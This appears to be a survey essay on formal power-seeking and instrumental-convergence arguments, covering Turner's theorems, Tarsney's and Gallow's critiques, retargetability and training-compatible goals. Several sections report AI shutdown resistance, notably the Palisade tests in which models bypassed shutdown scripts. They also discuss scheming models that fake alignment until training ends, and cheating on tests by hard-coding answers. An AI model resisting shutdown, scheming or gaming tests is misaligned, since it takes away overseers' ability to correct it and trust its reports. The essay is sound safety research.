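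Other commenters objected to the independence assumption. If two worlds differ only slightly, we should expect an agent to value them similarly, so learning how much it likes one should tell us something about the other. One commenter suggested a Gaussian process, a way of drawing random functions that can give nearby points similar values. Gallow's general defence was that he had tried to be charitable to the thesis by choosing the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who rejects it should say which distribution makes agents likely to seek power. This challenge is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why similar worlds should have unrelated values.

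Proposition 3 doesn't require independence. Inverting the desires still works if similar worlds have similar values, as long as the inverted desires are as likely as the originals. But independence makes a large difference to the answer to the commenter's question about technology. Suppose an agent wants to turn a dial that points to 0. It can turn the dial by 1 in either direction, or first improve its tools and then turn it by 10 in either direction. Each route has two possible results.

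If the four values are independent draws from the same distribution, improving the tools is best in half of all draws, because a turn of 10 tends to change the value no more than a turn of 1 does. If the value instead changes gradually along the dial, like a random walk outwards from 0 in each direction, distant positions differ more in value, and the better of the two distant positions tends to be better than anything nearby. Improving the tools is then best in about 68% of draws.

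This supports the commenter's view that greater control can be useful even when it doesn't add choices. It also shows how much depends on what counts as similar. If a robot's later options are all nearly alike, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, the extra options are worth much less.

### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms, and tried to identify what is right in the original idea. He represents choices as a decision tree, in which the agent chooses the branch at some points, the branch is random at others, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power at a position in the tree when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries there.

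The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in a looser sense than Gallow's. Tarsney requires only that:

- rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely they are;
- no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, unless it has no volume;
- the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

The first condition is the symmetry behind the orbits in the 2021 paper. Values needn't be independent, or symmetric around an average.

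He then asks how an agent would choose between two positions when one gives it more power. The tendency is *weak* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strict* if it is more likely to choose it, and *absolute* if it chooses it with probability 1. Each tendency must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. "Larger" can mean four things, and Propositions 1 to 4 give the strongest tendency for each.

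| Notion of power | When position A gives more power than position B | Strongest tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | strict (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each of them | absolute (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | A includes B in the first sense after some relabelling of outcomes | weak (Proposition 3) |
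| Permuted interiority | A includes B in the second sense after some relabelling of outcomes | strict (Proposition 4) |

*Inclusion.* Suppose B leads to tea and A lets the agent choose between tea and coffee. An agent that prefers coffee chooses A. An agent that prefers tea can get it either way, and Tarsney assumes that it chooses between A and B at random. Ignoring ties between tea and coffee, an agent with random preferences therefore chooses A three times out of four.

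*Interiority.* Suppose B gives tea, coffee and cocoa a probability of one-third each, and A lets the agent shift up to a tenth of the probability from any drink to any other. Every agent that prefers one drink to another can do better by shifting probability towards the one it prefers, so it will choose A. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power might have this effect, if they improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

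*Permuted inclusion.* In most real choices, each option lacks something the other offers, so neither of the previous notions applies. Relabelling outcomes lets us compare the sizes of two sets that contain different lotteries, as with the copies in the 2021 paper. But the larger set's extra lotteries may not attract agents that would otherwise choose the smaller set. In Tarsney's example, B gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is B with the first two outcomes swapped, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The extra lottery helps only agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have chosen A anyway. Agents with the opposite preference still choose B, so the split remains even.

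*Permuted interiority* gives A some room for improvement in every direction around its copy of B. Agents that were almost indifferent between B and its copy now prefer A, including some that had slightly preferred B, and this breaks the tie. An agent may still prefer B if it cares strongly about an outcome that B makes likely and A does not.

Tarsney considers Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. He accepts that his first two results are elementary but thinks they matter. If A has more power than B by interiority, every agent with a preference will accept *some* risk of a bad outcome to reach A instead of B, though that risk may be tiny.

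He also argues that survival and information fit the inclusion model fairly well. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which on a somewhat idealised view has the same effect as being destroyed. An agent that gets free information can ignore it. So neither agent loses any lottery it would otherwise have had. He is more cautious about resources, since few of them help with every goal.

### Why power can't rank every pair of positions

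These four notions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that, under his conditions, no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent. This means no single scale of power can always predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof compares two kinds of limited control, illustrated here with four outcomes. In a position we'll call Remove, the agent eliminates one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In Boost, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. The example has two agents, each of which values every outcome at either 0 or 1.

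| Agent | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all but one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent uses Remove to eliminate the only outcome it dislikes, which would have a probability of at least 1/6 under Boost. The second agent uses Boost to get the outcome it wants with probability 1/2, since Remove would give it a probability of at most 1/3.

The first agent prefers Remove whichever outcome it dislikes, and the second prefers Boost whichever outcome it wants. Rearranging the utilities therefore changes neither preference, so all four members of the first agent's orbit prefer Remove and all four members of the second's prefer Boost. A random agent will almost certainly choose Remove if nearly all random agents resemble the first, and Boost if nearly all resemble the second. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's conditions, so ranking either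 position above the other fails for one distribution, and ranking them equal fails for both.

He considers a scale that seems natural, which takes the highest probability with which the agent can bring about some outcome in a given set and averages it over all possible sets. With four outcomes, Remove and Boost both score about 0.65. This suggests that a random agent is equally likely to choose either, but under each of the two distributions nearly every agent makes the same choice.

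Gallow's conditions imply even odds that Remove is better. Remove is better when the average value of the middle two of the four outcomes is higher than the average of the best and the worst. Reversing the agent's desires reverses this comparison, and it turns an agent that is content with all but one outcome into an agent that wants only one. Gallow, unlike Tarsney, assumes that these two kinds of agent are equally common.

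Tarsney concludes that predicting some choices requires knowing something about how agents get their goals. Protecting against a few bad outcomes is valuable when goals are easy to satisfy, while raising the chances of a few good outcomes is valuable when goals are demanding.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Agents may disagree about the value of more limited kinds of control, but no expected utility maximiser ranks anything above absolute power, because it makes every possible lottery available. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but he argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries.

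Suppose an agent can give any of the four outcomes a probability of 95%, with the other three sharing the remaining 5% equally. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes would choose this near-absolute power over Boost. If the four utilities are independent uniform draws, about 99.9% of agents would also choose it over Remove. An agent that is content with all but one outcome is an exception, since it gets a utility of 1 from Remove and only about 0.98 from near-absolute power.

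The two agents differ much more in the risks they would take. The agent that wants only one outcome would give up Boost for a chance at near-absolute power, even with a 47% chance of failing and ending up with something worthless to it. The easily satisfied agent, with Remove already available, would take no risk. This agrees with Tarsney's qualification that absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much.

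His result therefore predicts most about a machine with a good chance of gaining overwhelming control. It predicts much less about machines in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have to deal with rivals and pursuing power closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. The decision trees don't show whether future AI systems will have a good chance of gaining overwhelming control, which depends on their abilities and our defences.

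One agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would give way if another suggested different toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves the conditions for this to future work.

### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

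Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about the word "power". Gallow finds a bias towards having more choices later, but denies that this is a bias towards power in any natural sense. Tarsney uses "power" for something very similar, because an agent with more choices can usually bring about a wider range of lotteries. Both conclude that instrumental convergence contains some truth but doesn't establish a catastrophe by itself.

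Gallow and Tarsney also differ about what an agent can care about, and this affects the predictions. Gallow lets the agent's desires depend on its choice as well as on the results. Tarsney's examples treat two routes to the same result as equally good. If outcomes always include the agent's choice, two different routes can't lead to the same lottery, so simple inclusion can never hold.

Two small examples show the difference. In the first, an agent can be destroyed or stay on, and if it stays on it can idle or work. Being destroyed has the same effect on everything else as idling. In the second, an agent must guess how a hidden coin landed and can look first without penalty. The table assumes independent, identical normal distributions, with ties broken at random.

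| Choice | If only the result matters | If the choice also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays on | 75% | 67% |
| Agent looks at the coin | 100% | 70% |

If only the result matters, no agent has a reason to prefer being destroyed, though some are indifferent, but if the choice matters too, one agent in three prefers being destroyed. Gallow's approach seems to better represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, since we can't rule out that the agent has preferences about its own survival. But real goals may mostly concern results, in which case Tarsney's figures will be more accurate.

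Tarsney says he hasn't analysed agents with preferences about their own actions. He expects such preferences to rule out absolute convergence but weaker tendencies to remain, since an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. The results in the second column match what he expects in these two cases.

The coin example also counts against Gallow's suggestion that an agent may be slightly less likely to choose to improve its own mind, because doing so may leave more to chance. Learning a relevant fact, the simplest such improvement, leaves less to chance and so is more likely to be chosen, even on his assumptions, because the agent gains control over whether its guess is right. He may still be right about a deeper change whose effects on the agent's later choices are hard to foresee.

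Gallow and Tarsney agree more about real AI systems than their papers' titles suggest. Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that a machine's desires are a random sample, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that real machines will have randomly generated goals or anything close to them.

### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's informal argument takes for granted that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would *promote* almost any goal. The philosopher Sharadin questions this premise in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The obvious interpretation is that acquiring the resources would make success more likely, but we then have to specify a baseline for comparison.

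Philosophers have proposed several baselines for judging whether an act promotes a goal, and each gives the wrong result in some cases. If we compare an act with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet a job applicant might get the job only if he refrains from pestering the department. If we compare an act with what would have happened without it, emailing the head of department can't promote the applicant's goal when he would otherwise have emailed the dean with equal success. A third proposal compares the probability of success before and after the act. Suppose an academic has a 91% chance of tenure because she will probably publish regularly, and her chance falls to 75% if she publishes only sporadically. Sporadic publication would then count as working against tenure, even though publishing nothing would leave her with almost no chance.

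Sharadin therefore prefers to say that one act *rather than another* promotes a goal. This splits Bostrom's premise into several claims. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals don't require it. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin compares the argument to a warning that a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, when this means only that he would do better to eat people than poison.

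Sharadin's objection is a good one against the bare claim that resources are "useful for almost any goal". It has less force against Tarsney and Gallow, who always compare specified alternatives. In their terms, Sharadin's point is that moderate resources may already offer the lottery the agent wants most, so more resources would make no difference.

A defender could reply that success is rarely certain. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips could always use more resources to check its count, and an agent that cares about nothing else will take any increase in its chances that has no downside. Open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, give an agent a much stronger reason to seek resources. Sharadin replies that we have no grounds for expecting most goals to be open-ended, and that an argument that claims to assume nothing about an agent's goals can't rely on their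 being open-ended. He also thinks that any reasons of this kind are likely to be extremely weak. A very weak reason is enough to move an agent when acting on it has no downside, but not when it takes time or risks a conflict with people.

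## From optimal policies to trained systems

The 2021 theorems leave out training, which gives an AI system whatever goals it has. They start with an agent that already follows the best policy for its reward function, and no deployed system does that. The coffee robot has only 12 policies, so we can compare them all by hand. A robot in a real office has more policies than anyone could list, sees only part of its surroundings and must learn from a limited number of attempts. Turner and colleagues concede that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

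An example in the paper's appendix shows why this isn't automatic. An agent can go left or right, and has an astronomical number of possible actions in each place. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An optimal agent therefore has two outcomes to choose from on the left and three on the right. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it effectively has only one outcome on the right. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, going left gives both agents POWER of 2/3. Going right gives the optimal agent 3/4 but the learner only 1/2, so the learner has more POWER if it goes left.

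The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a broader objection in an early online exchange with Turner. He argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill. Perhaps neural networks are good at learning rules of conduct and bad at planning towards outcomes. Training on almost any reward function would then produce agents that score well and never develop the usual instrumental goals. Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, as long as we then ask which differences from reality matter. (He later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies.)

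Two later papers are attempts to bring the theorems closer to trained systems. One drops the assumption that the agent makes the best choice, and the other addresses which goal the agent would learn.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the optimal policy with any decision procedure that has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, the reward function that a developer uses in training, or just a number. For a given setting, the procedure favours one set of outcomes, A, over another, B, if it is more likely to produce an outcome in A than one in B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some rearrangement of the setting makes it favour B in every case where it previously favoured A.

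The main theorem uses several rearrangements at once. Suppose that for each orbit we can find n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

1. Each one turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into a setting that favours B.
2. The new setting is always one that we are willing to count.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same new setting, even if we apply them to different settings that favour A.

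Then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

The proof is short. Each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner. The hard part is showing that a particular procedure meets the conditions.

In the toy world, let A be Off and let B be the three rooms. We can swap the reward of Off with that of the Lab, the Library or the Garden, so n is 3. The new theorem guarantees at least three votes to one against Off, the same majority we counted earlier for rewards that are all different. More swaps guarantee a stronger tendency, provided that their results don't overlap. The 2021 paper had left this point open.

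### Agents that settle for good enough

The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise anything, such as a *satisficer*, which accepts any outcome that reaches some threshold. In Turner's version, it picks at random from the acceptable outcomes. Suppose the four final states of the toy world have values of 10, 6, 4 and 2 in some order. For each of the 24 possible orders, we can check whether the robot is more likely to end up Off or in one of the rooms.

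| Lowest acceptable value | Off more likely | Equally likely | A room more likely | Average chance of Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 25% |

In the first row, only the best outcome is good enough, so the result is the same as for a maximiser. With lower standards, the robot accepts more outcomes but is no more likely to choose Off. The model therefore doesn't support the idea that a machine with modest ambitions will be easier to switch off.

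Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any procedure that decides purely by the expected utility of outcomes, when B contains enough copies of A. This includes a robot that always picks the worst outcome by its own standards. The formal definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "retargetable". A robot that always shuts itself down doesn't qualify, but one that ignores its settings and picks one of the four final states at random does, because it never favours Off and so never needs redirecting.

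These results depend on the robot choosing among outcomes rather than moves. A robot that picks its first move at random goes to the Dock half the time, even though three of the four final states lie the other way. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. A Pac-Man player who picks a random ending and knows how to reach it will probably have to survive for a while first, whereas one who presses buttons at random will probably die early.

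The prediction can even reverse, depending on what the settings attach to. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five available actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four were fatal. If rewards attach to actions, an agent that picks the most rewarding action would usually pick a fatal one, because four of the five are fatal. If rewards attach to later outcomes, the agent would usually climb down, because living leads to more outcomes than dying. We therefore can't apply the theorem to a trained system until we know which of its features training can redirect.

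The theorem covers at least one learning process. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a simple algorithm that tries different first actions, estimates the reward of each and settles on the one that seems best. They prove that at least four times as many reward functions lead it to prefer one of the other four actions as lead it to prefer climbing down. The algorithm is about as simple as reinforcement learning gets, but the proof doesn't require it to learn perfectly.

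### The argument about Montezuma's Revenge

As a harder case, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* would leave the first room. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game has been very difficult for learning algorithms because it rarely gives rewards.

They first imagine a perfect planner that cares only about what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. It can reach far more screens by leaving the room, because there are other rooms to visit and more combinations of items and points to collect. If there are n times as many screens outside as inside, at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying.

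They then consider a more realistic reward that gives a fixed number of points for each item the player holds at the end. The settings are now the point values of the four kinds of item, and whether training is retargetable depends on how well the algorithm explores.

- DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, can't learn to leave the first room. No arrangement of item values will get it out, so it isn't retargetable.
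- A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If its agent stays in the first room, where there is only a key, then the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values sends the agent after the sword.
- Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021 that explores much more thoroughly, should be easier still to redirect.

In the second case, an agent that explores all four rooms can finish with both the key and the sword. If both have positive values, having both is better than having either alone, so an agent that had mastered those rooms would leave regardless of the values. The swap matters only for an agent that can fetch the sword but hasn't learned to collect both.

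Turner and Tadepalli argue all of this from the layout of the game and from what was already known about how well the algorithms play it. They didn't train agents with rearranged item values and count how many left the room. Turner has pointed out that researchers could run this kind of test in a simulated world by varying the rewards and checking whether the trained behaviour changes with them.

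Turner and Tadepalli speculate from the game that better training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. In 2022, they wrote that existing agents were harmless because these agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist people. They seem right that better methods will be more retargetable, since a method that can train a machine for only one task isn't much use. But a highly retargetable method also lets its owner aim for an agent that accepts shutdown, so predicting power-seeking from the count still requires the symmetry premise. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that we will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

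### Goals compatible with training

A reward can't shape a network if the agent never receives it. Turner and Tadepalli make this point about rewards outside the first room, and it also applies to shutdown. If a robot never encounters its off switch in training, changing the reward for Off doesn't affect the trained network. Swapping that reward with the Lab's can't redirect the robot, so the theorem doesn't apply if the settings are training rewards.

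Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, avoid this problem by counting goals the agent might have *learned*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal we can write as a reward function, which may differ from the one the trainers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. These goals may still lead to very different behaviour after training.

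Their example is CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though all the feedback in training was correct.

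Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. They also assume that it can't return to any state it saw in training. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice.
2. Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of some new state the agent could visit again and again.
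3. The agent saw neither state in training, so the swapped goal should fit its training behaviour equally well.
4. Under the swapped goal, staying on is better, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly.

If there are n suitable states to swap with, at least n times as many compatible goals favour staying on as favour shutdown. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour staying on, which is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

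A state is suitable if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. With a discount rate of 0.9, a room where the agent could stay forever is suitable if it is no more than 22 steps away. With a rate of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. A higher discount rate therefore gives the agent more states to swap with, which is why Krakovna and Kramar's result gets stronger as the rate approaches 1.

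Step 3 needs a condition that isn't among the listed assumptions. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 spends its training at a desk, where it receives a reward of 1 per step, and never opens a door to an unfamiliar wing of the building. The door leads to a lobby with no reward. From there, the robot can shut down for a single reward of 5 or stay in a laboratory for a reward of 0. Going through the door is worth about 4 and staying at the desk is worth 9, so the robot was right to stay there during training. If the two rewards are swapped, the laboratory gives a reward of 5 at every step, and going through the door is worth about 40. A robot with this goal would have opened the door during training, so the swapped goal isn't compatible with what the robot did.

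The proof holds if the agent couldn't have reached the new situation during training. CoinRun meets this condition because the agent can't move the coin. It is less clear that a system meets it if the system had chances to interfere with its off switch during training and didn't take them.

### Whether shutdown pays once or forever

The result also depends on how the model treats shutdown. In the 2021 paper, an agent that has shut down keeps receiving the reward for being off at every step, whereas in Krakovna and Kramar's proof it receives that reward only once. This can make a large difference. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 can either shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there, and that the four rewards are drawn independently.

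| Range of rewards (uniform) | Shutdown best if Off pays forever | Shutdown best if Off pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25% | 0.025% |
| −1 to 0 | 25% | 86% |

Shutdown ends the stream of rewards, so almost no goal favours it when rewards are positive, but most goals do when rewards are negative. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative, and list this among the assumptions they would like others to relax. The assumption matters because trainers often give an agent a small penalty for every step to make it finish sooner. An agent that learned a goal that includes this penalty might switch itself off to avoid further penalties.

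### How training selects a goal

Krakovna and Kramar get from a share of goals to a prediction by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Strictly speaking, no uniform distribution over the whole set exists, because multiplying all the rewards in a compatible goal by any positive number gives another compatible goal. The argument needs every rearrangement of the unseen states' rewards to be equally likely. This is the symmetry premise again, restricted to states that the agent didn't encounter in training.

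The restriction is an improvement because it lets training shape the agent's goal wherever the agent received feedback, which answers the complaint that the 2021 theorems ignore the designers. But it treats training as having no influence on unfamiliar situations, and CoinRun is evidence against that. The compatible set includes goals that assign arbitrary values to places in the new levels, so an agent with a goal chosen at random from this set would head for an arbitrary spot. The real agent headed for the end of the level because it had learned something simple that carried over.

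An agent's reaction to an unfamiliar off switch probably also depends on what it has learned. If it has learned to finish its task no matter what, it will probably avoid the switch until it has finished. If it has learned to stop when people tell it to, that habit may carry over to the new switch. We can't work out which is more likely by counting unseen states.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, reaches a similar verdict. It describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic rather than experimental, and argues that the result replaces the idealisation of optimality with one of compatibility with training. This seems fair, and Krakovna and Kramar openly list six simplifying assumptions in their conclusion, including that the goal is chosen at random and that the agent learns a goal at all.

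### Turner's doubts about reward

Turner came to think that he had misunderstood what reward does in his earlier work. In a 2022 essay, he argued that reward isn't, in general, what a trained agent is trying to get. He later added disclaimers on this point to the 2021 paper. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli also explain that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, and that reward changes a network without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations.

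We can see what he means by looking at a simple learning rule. Suppose a robot goes to the Kitchen with probability p, and a single adjustable number x controls p. If it goes to the Kitchen and receives a reward, the algorithm changes x by

learning rate × reward × (1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises x by 0.05 and p to about 0.512. A reward of 2 raises x by 0.1 and p to about 0.525. The reward determines how much more likely the robot becomes to go to the Kitchen, but the robot has no representation of reward and no plan to get more of it.

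In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the bin, which were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may therefore come to care about tidying. If it later discovers the button, it won't necessarily want to press it. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it could turn it into a robot that no longer tidies.

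If a trained agent isn't trying to maximise its training reward, we can't predict its behaviour by applying the 2021 theorems to that reward function. Some learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy, but Turner argues that the proofs require conditions that fail in the real world. For example, they require the agent to try every action at least once, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

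His second doubt is about predicting what training will produce by counting possibilities. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, mainly attacks the claim that training will probably produce *schemers*, AI systems that pretend to share our aims while pursuing their own. One argument for this claim is that many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Turner replies with the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets the samples right gets nearly all the rest wrong. If we judged by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail, yet trained networks do learn to add.

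The same essay includes Turner's two power-seeking papers among the "irrelevant counting arguments". This criticism is somewhat unfair to the theorems, which remain true as statements about orbits, but it applies directly to Krakovna and Kramar's random choice of goal. A goal that fits the training data and assigns arbitrary values to everything else is much like a function that gives correct answers to 992 sums and arbitrary answers to the rest.

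Evan Hubinger, who defends the argument about schemers, responded that we should count the network's possible internal settings instead of the functions it might compute. This is better because many different settings can produce the same function, and training may be more likely to find a function that many settings produce. However, Turner notes that Hubinger agrees we don't understand the space of settings well enough to do the counting, so the reply only outlines a possible argument.

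In his 2024 essay, Turner's doubts do not extend to systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and he says he worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. For such systems, the original argument about the coffee robot does not depend on counting possible goals, because somebody has given the system its goal.

### Replies on behalf of the theorems

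Some critics think Turner went too far about reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern disputed his claim and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner's 2022 argument was about *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust behaviour directly, as in the Kitchen example. Other methods plan ahead, such as the one used by AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. It searches through possible moves and uses the results to improve. "Trying to score highly" is a much more natural description of a system that explicitly searches for high-scoring plans.

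Turner has also revised part of his argument. In 2022, he thought a system was unlikely to start out thinking about reward, so training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. But language models are trained on a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about AI systems that chase reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in far less than 1% of trials.

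He distinguishes this from the cheating that researchers often observe in language models, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A model can learn these shortcuts without caring about the reward signal. The distinction matters less for the theorems than it might seem, because an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants its code to pass the tests both have a goal, and either might do better by staying on.

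This suggests that the best defense of the theorems is to apply them to learned goals instead of training rewards. Turner himself has said that we can learn something interesting from them about the goals a system might use internally when it plans. Retargetability fits this reading well, because it requires that changing the reward function changes what the trained agent brings about, but not that the agent wants the reward. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities even if they never thought about the circuitry.

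*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a different kind of argument, based on learned goals. It supposes that a very capable system has acquired some broad goal that its trainers didn't intend. While the system expects its trainers to penalise bad behaviour, it has a reason to behave well, so it earns high rewards. These rewards reinforce the unintended goal along with the good behaviour. Once the system detects that training is over, it can pursue power more openly.

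If this is right, training strengthens some of the dangerous goals rather than selecting among compatible goals at random, and n/(n + 1) could be an underestimate. The argument doesn't depend on counting, so Turner's example about addition doesn't apply to it. But it assumes a system that already has a broad unintended goal and understands its own situation. That assumption needs separate support, which the power-seeking theorems can't provide.

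Thorstad doubts that learned goals will go wrong badly enough to pose an existential threat. He grants that simple agents misgeneralise. One that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, then caused deforestation elsewhere. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer and milder as systems train on a wider range of situations. He argues that to pose an existential threat, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment.

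He tried this informally on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. It also rejected the strategy of collecting keys without opening chests.

This is good evidence that the model understands what people want, which earlier writers often assumed a machine might not. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals. A model can answer a question about ethics correctly and still behave differently in the middle of a long task. The misaligned system in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* would also give the right answer. To learn how a model treats its own shutdown, we have to test it in a situation where it can affect whether it is shut down.

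### Shutdown tests on language models

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the research group Palisade, ran tests of this kind in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave language models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer, and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models altered or bypassed the shutdown program so they could finish. In Palisade's first results, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions didn't ask it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did.

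The large drop suggests a simple rival explanation, that the model was trying to follow ambiguous instructions. They gave it a set of problems to finish but didn't make clear that shutdown took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they stated plainly that the shutdown instruction came first, the models they tested complied. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on a wider range of models and still found some resistance, although its frequency depended heavily on the wording. Ambiguity seems to explain much, but perhaps not all, of the behaviour.

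Even the ambiguous runs have some bearing on instrumental convergence. A model that disables a shutdown program so that it can finish its maths problems is acting like the coffee robot, and needs no desire to survive. But there are other possible explanations. For example, training may have rewarded models so consistently for getting around obstacles that they do the same with a shutdown program, without inferring that shutdown would stop them from finishing.

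These experiments don't test the theorems. The theorems compare large numbers of goals or training settings, while each experiment examines a few finished models whose goals nobody knows. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would still be true if every existing model accepted shutdown, and we might conclude only that developers had chosen their settings well. If every model resisted, the cause might be something all the developers did in training rather than the number of available outcomes. The experiments are separate evidence about Goal Pursuit, and they are probably more useful than the theorems for predicting what the next model will do. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

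Researchers could more directly test the assumptions that connect the theorems to training. For retargetability, they could train one agent on each of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the toy world's final states, and count how many end up Off. A retargetable training method should produce about six. For Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, they could train many agents on the same task with different random starting points, then put them all in an unfamiliar building with three rooms and an off switch. If training chose at random among compatible goals, at least three-quarters of the agents should avoid the switch, and they should settle in different rooms. If nearly all of them went to the same room, the way CoinRun agents all run to the end of the level, random choice among goals would describe training poorly, even if no agent switched itself off.

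## What knowledge a correct reading requires

Ofer, who listed the theorems' limits under the transcript of Carlsmith's talk, suspected that very few people understood the 2021 paper's main theorems, even though the alignment community had praised the work highly. He reported spending more than 40 hours reading, discussing and thinking about the paper. His suspicion is plausible, since the main text alone has 22 numbered definitions, many of which build on earlier ones. But someone could master all 22 and still draw the wrong conclusion about AI systems, because knowing the definitions isn't enough to determine which systems they fit.

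### Five tasks

Reading the theorems correctly involves at least five tasks, and they take different kinds of knowledge.

| Task | A typical question | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Following the statements | Does "most" mean a large majority? | general mathematics |
| Checking the conditions in a given environment | Can the agent come back after this action? | Markov decision processes (MDPs) |
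| Judging whether a trained system has a reward-like goal | Does training leave the system with something it tries to bring about? | experience of training models |
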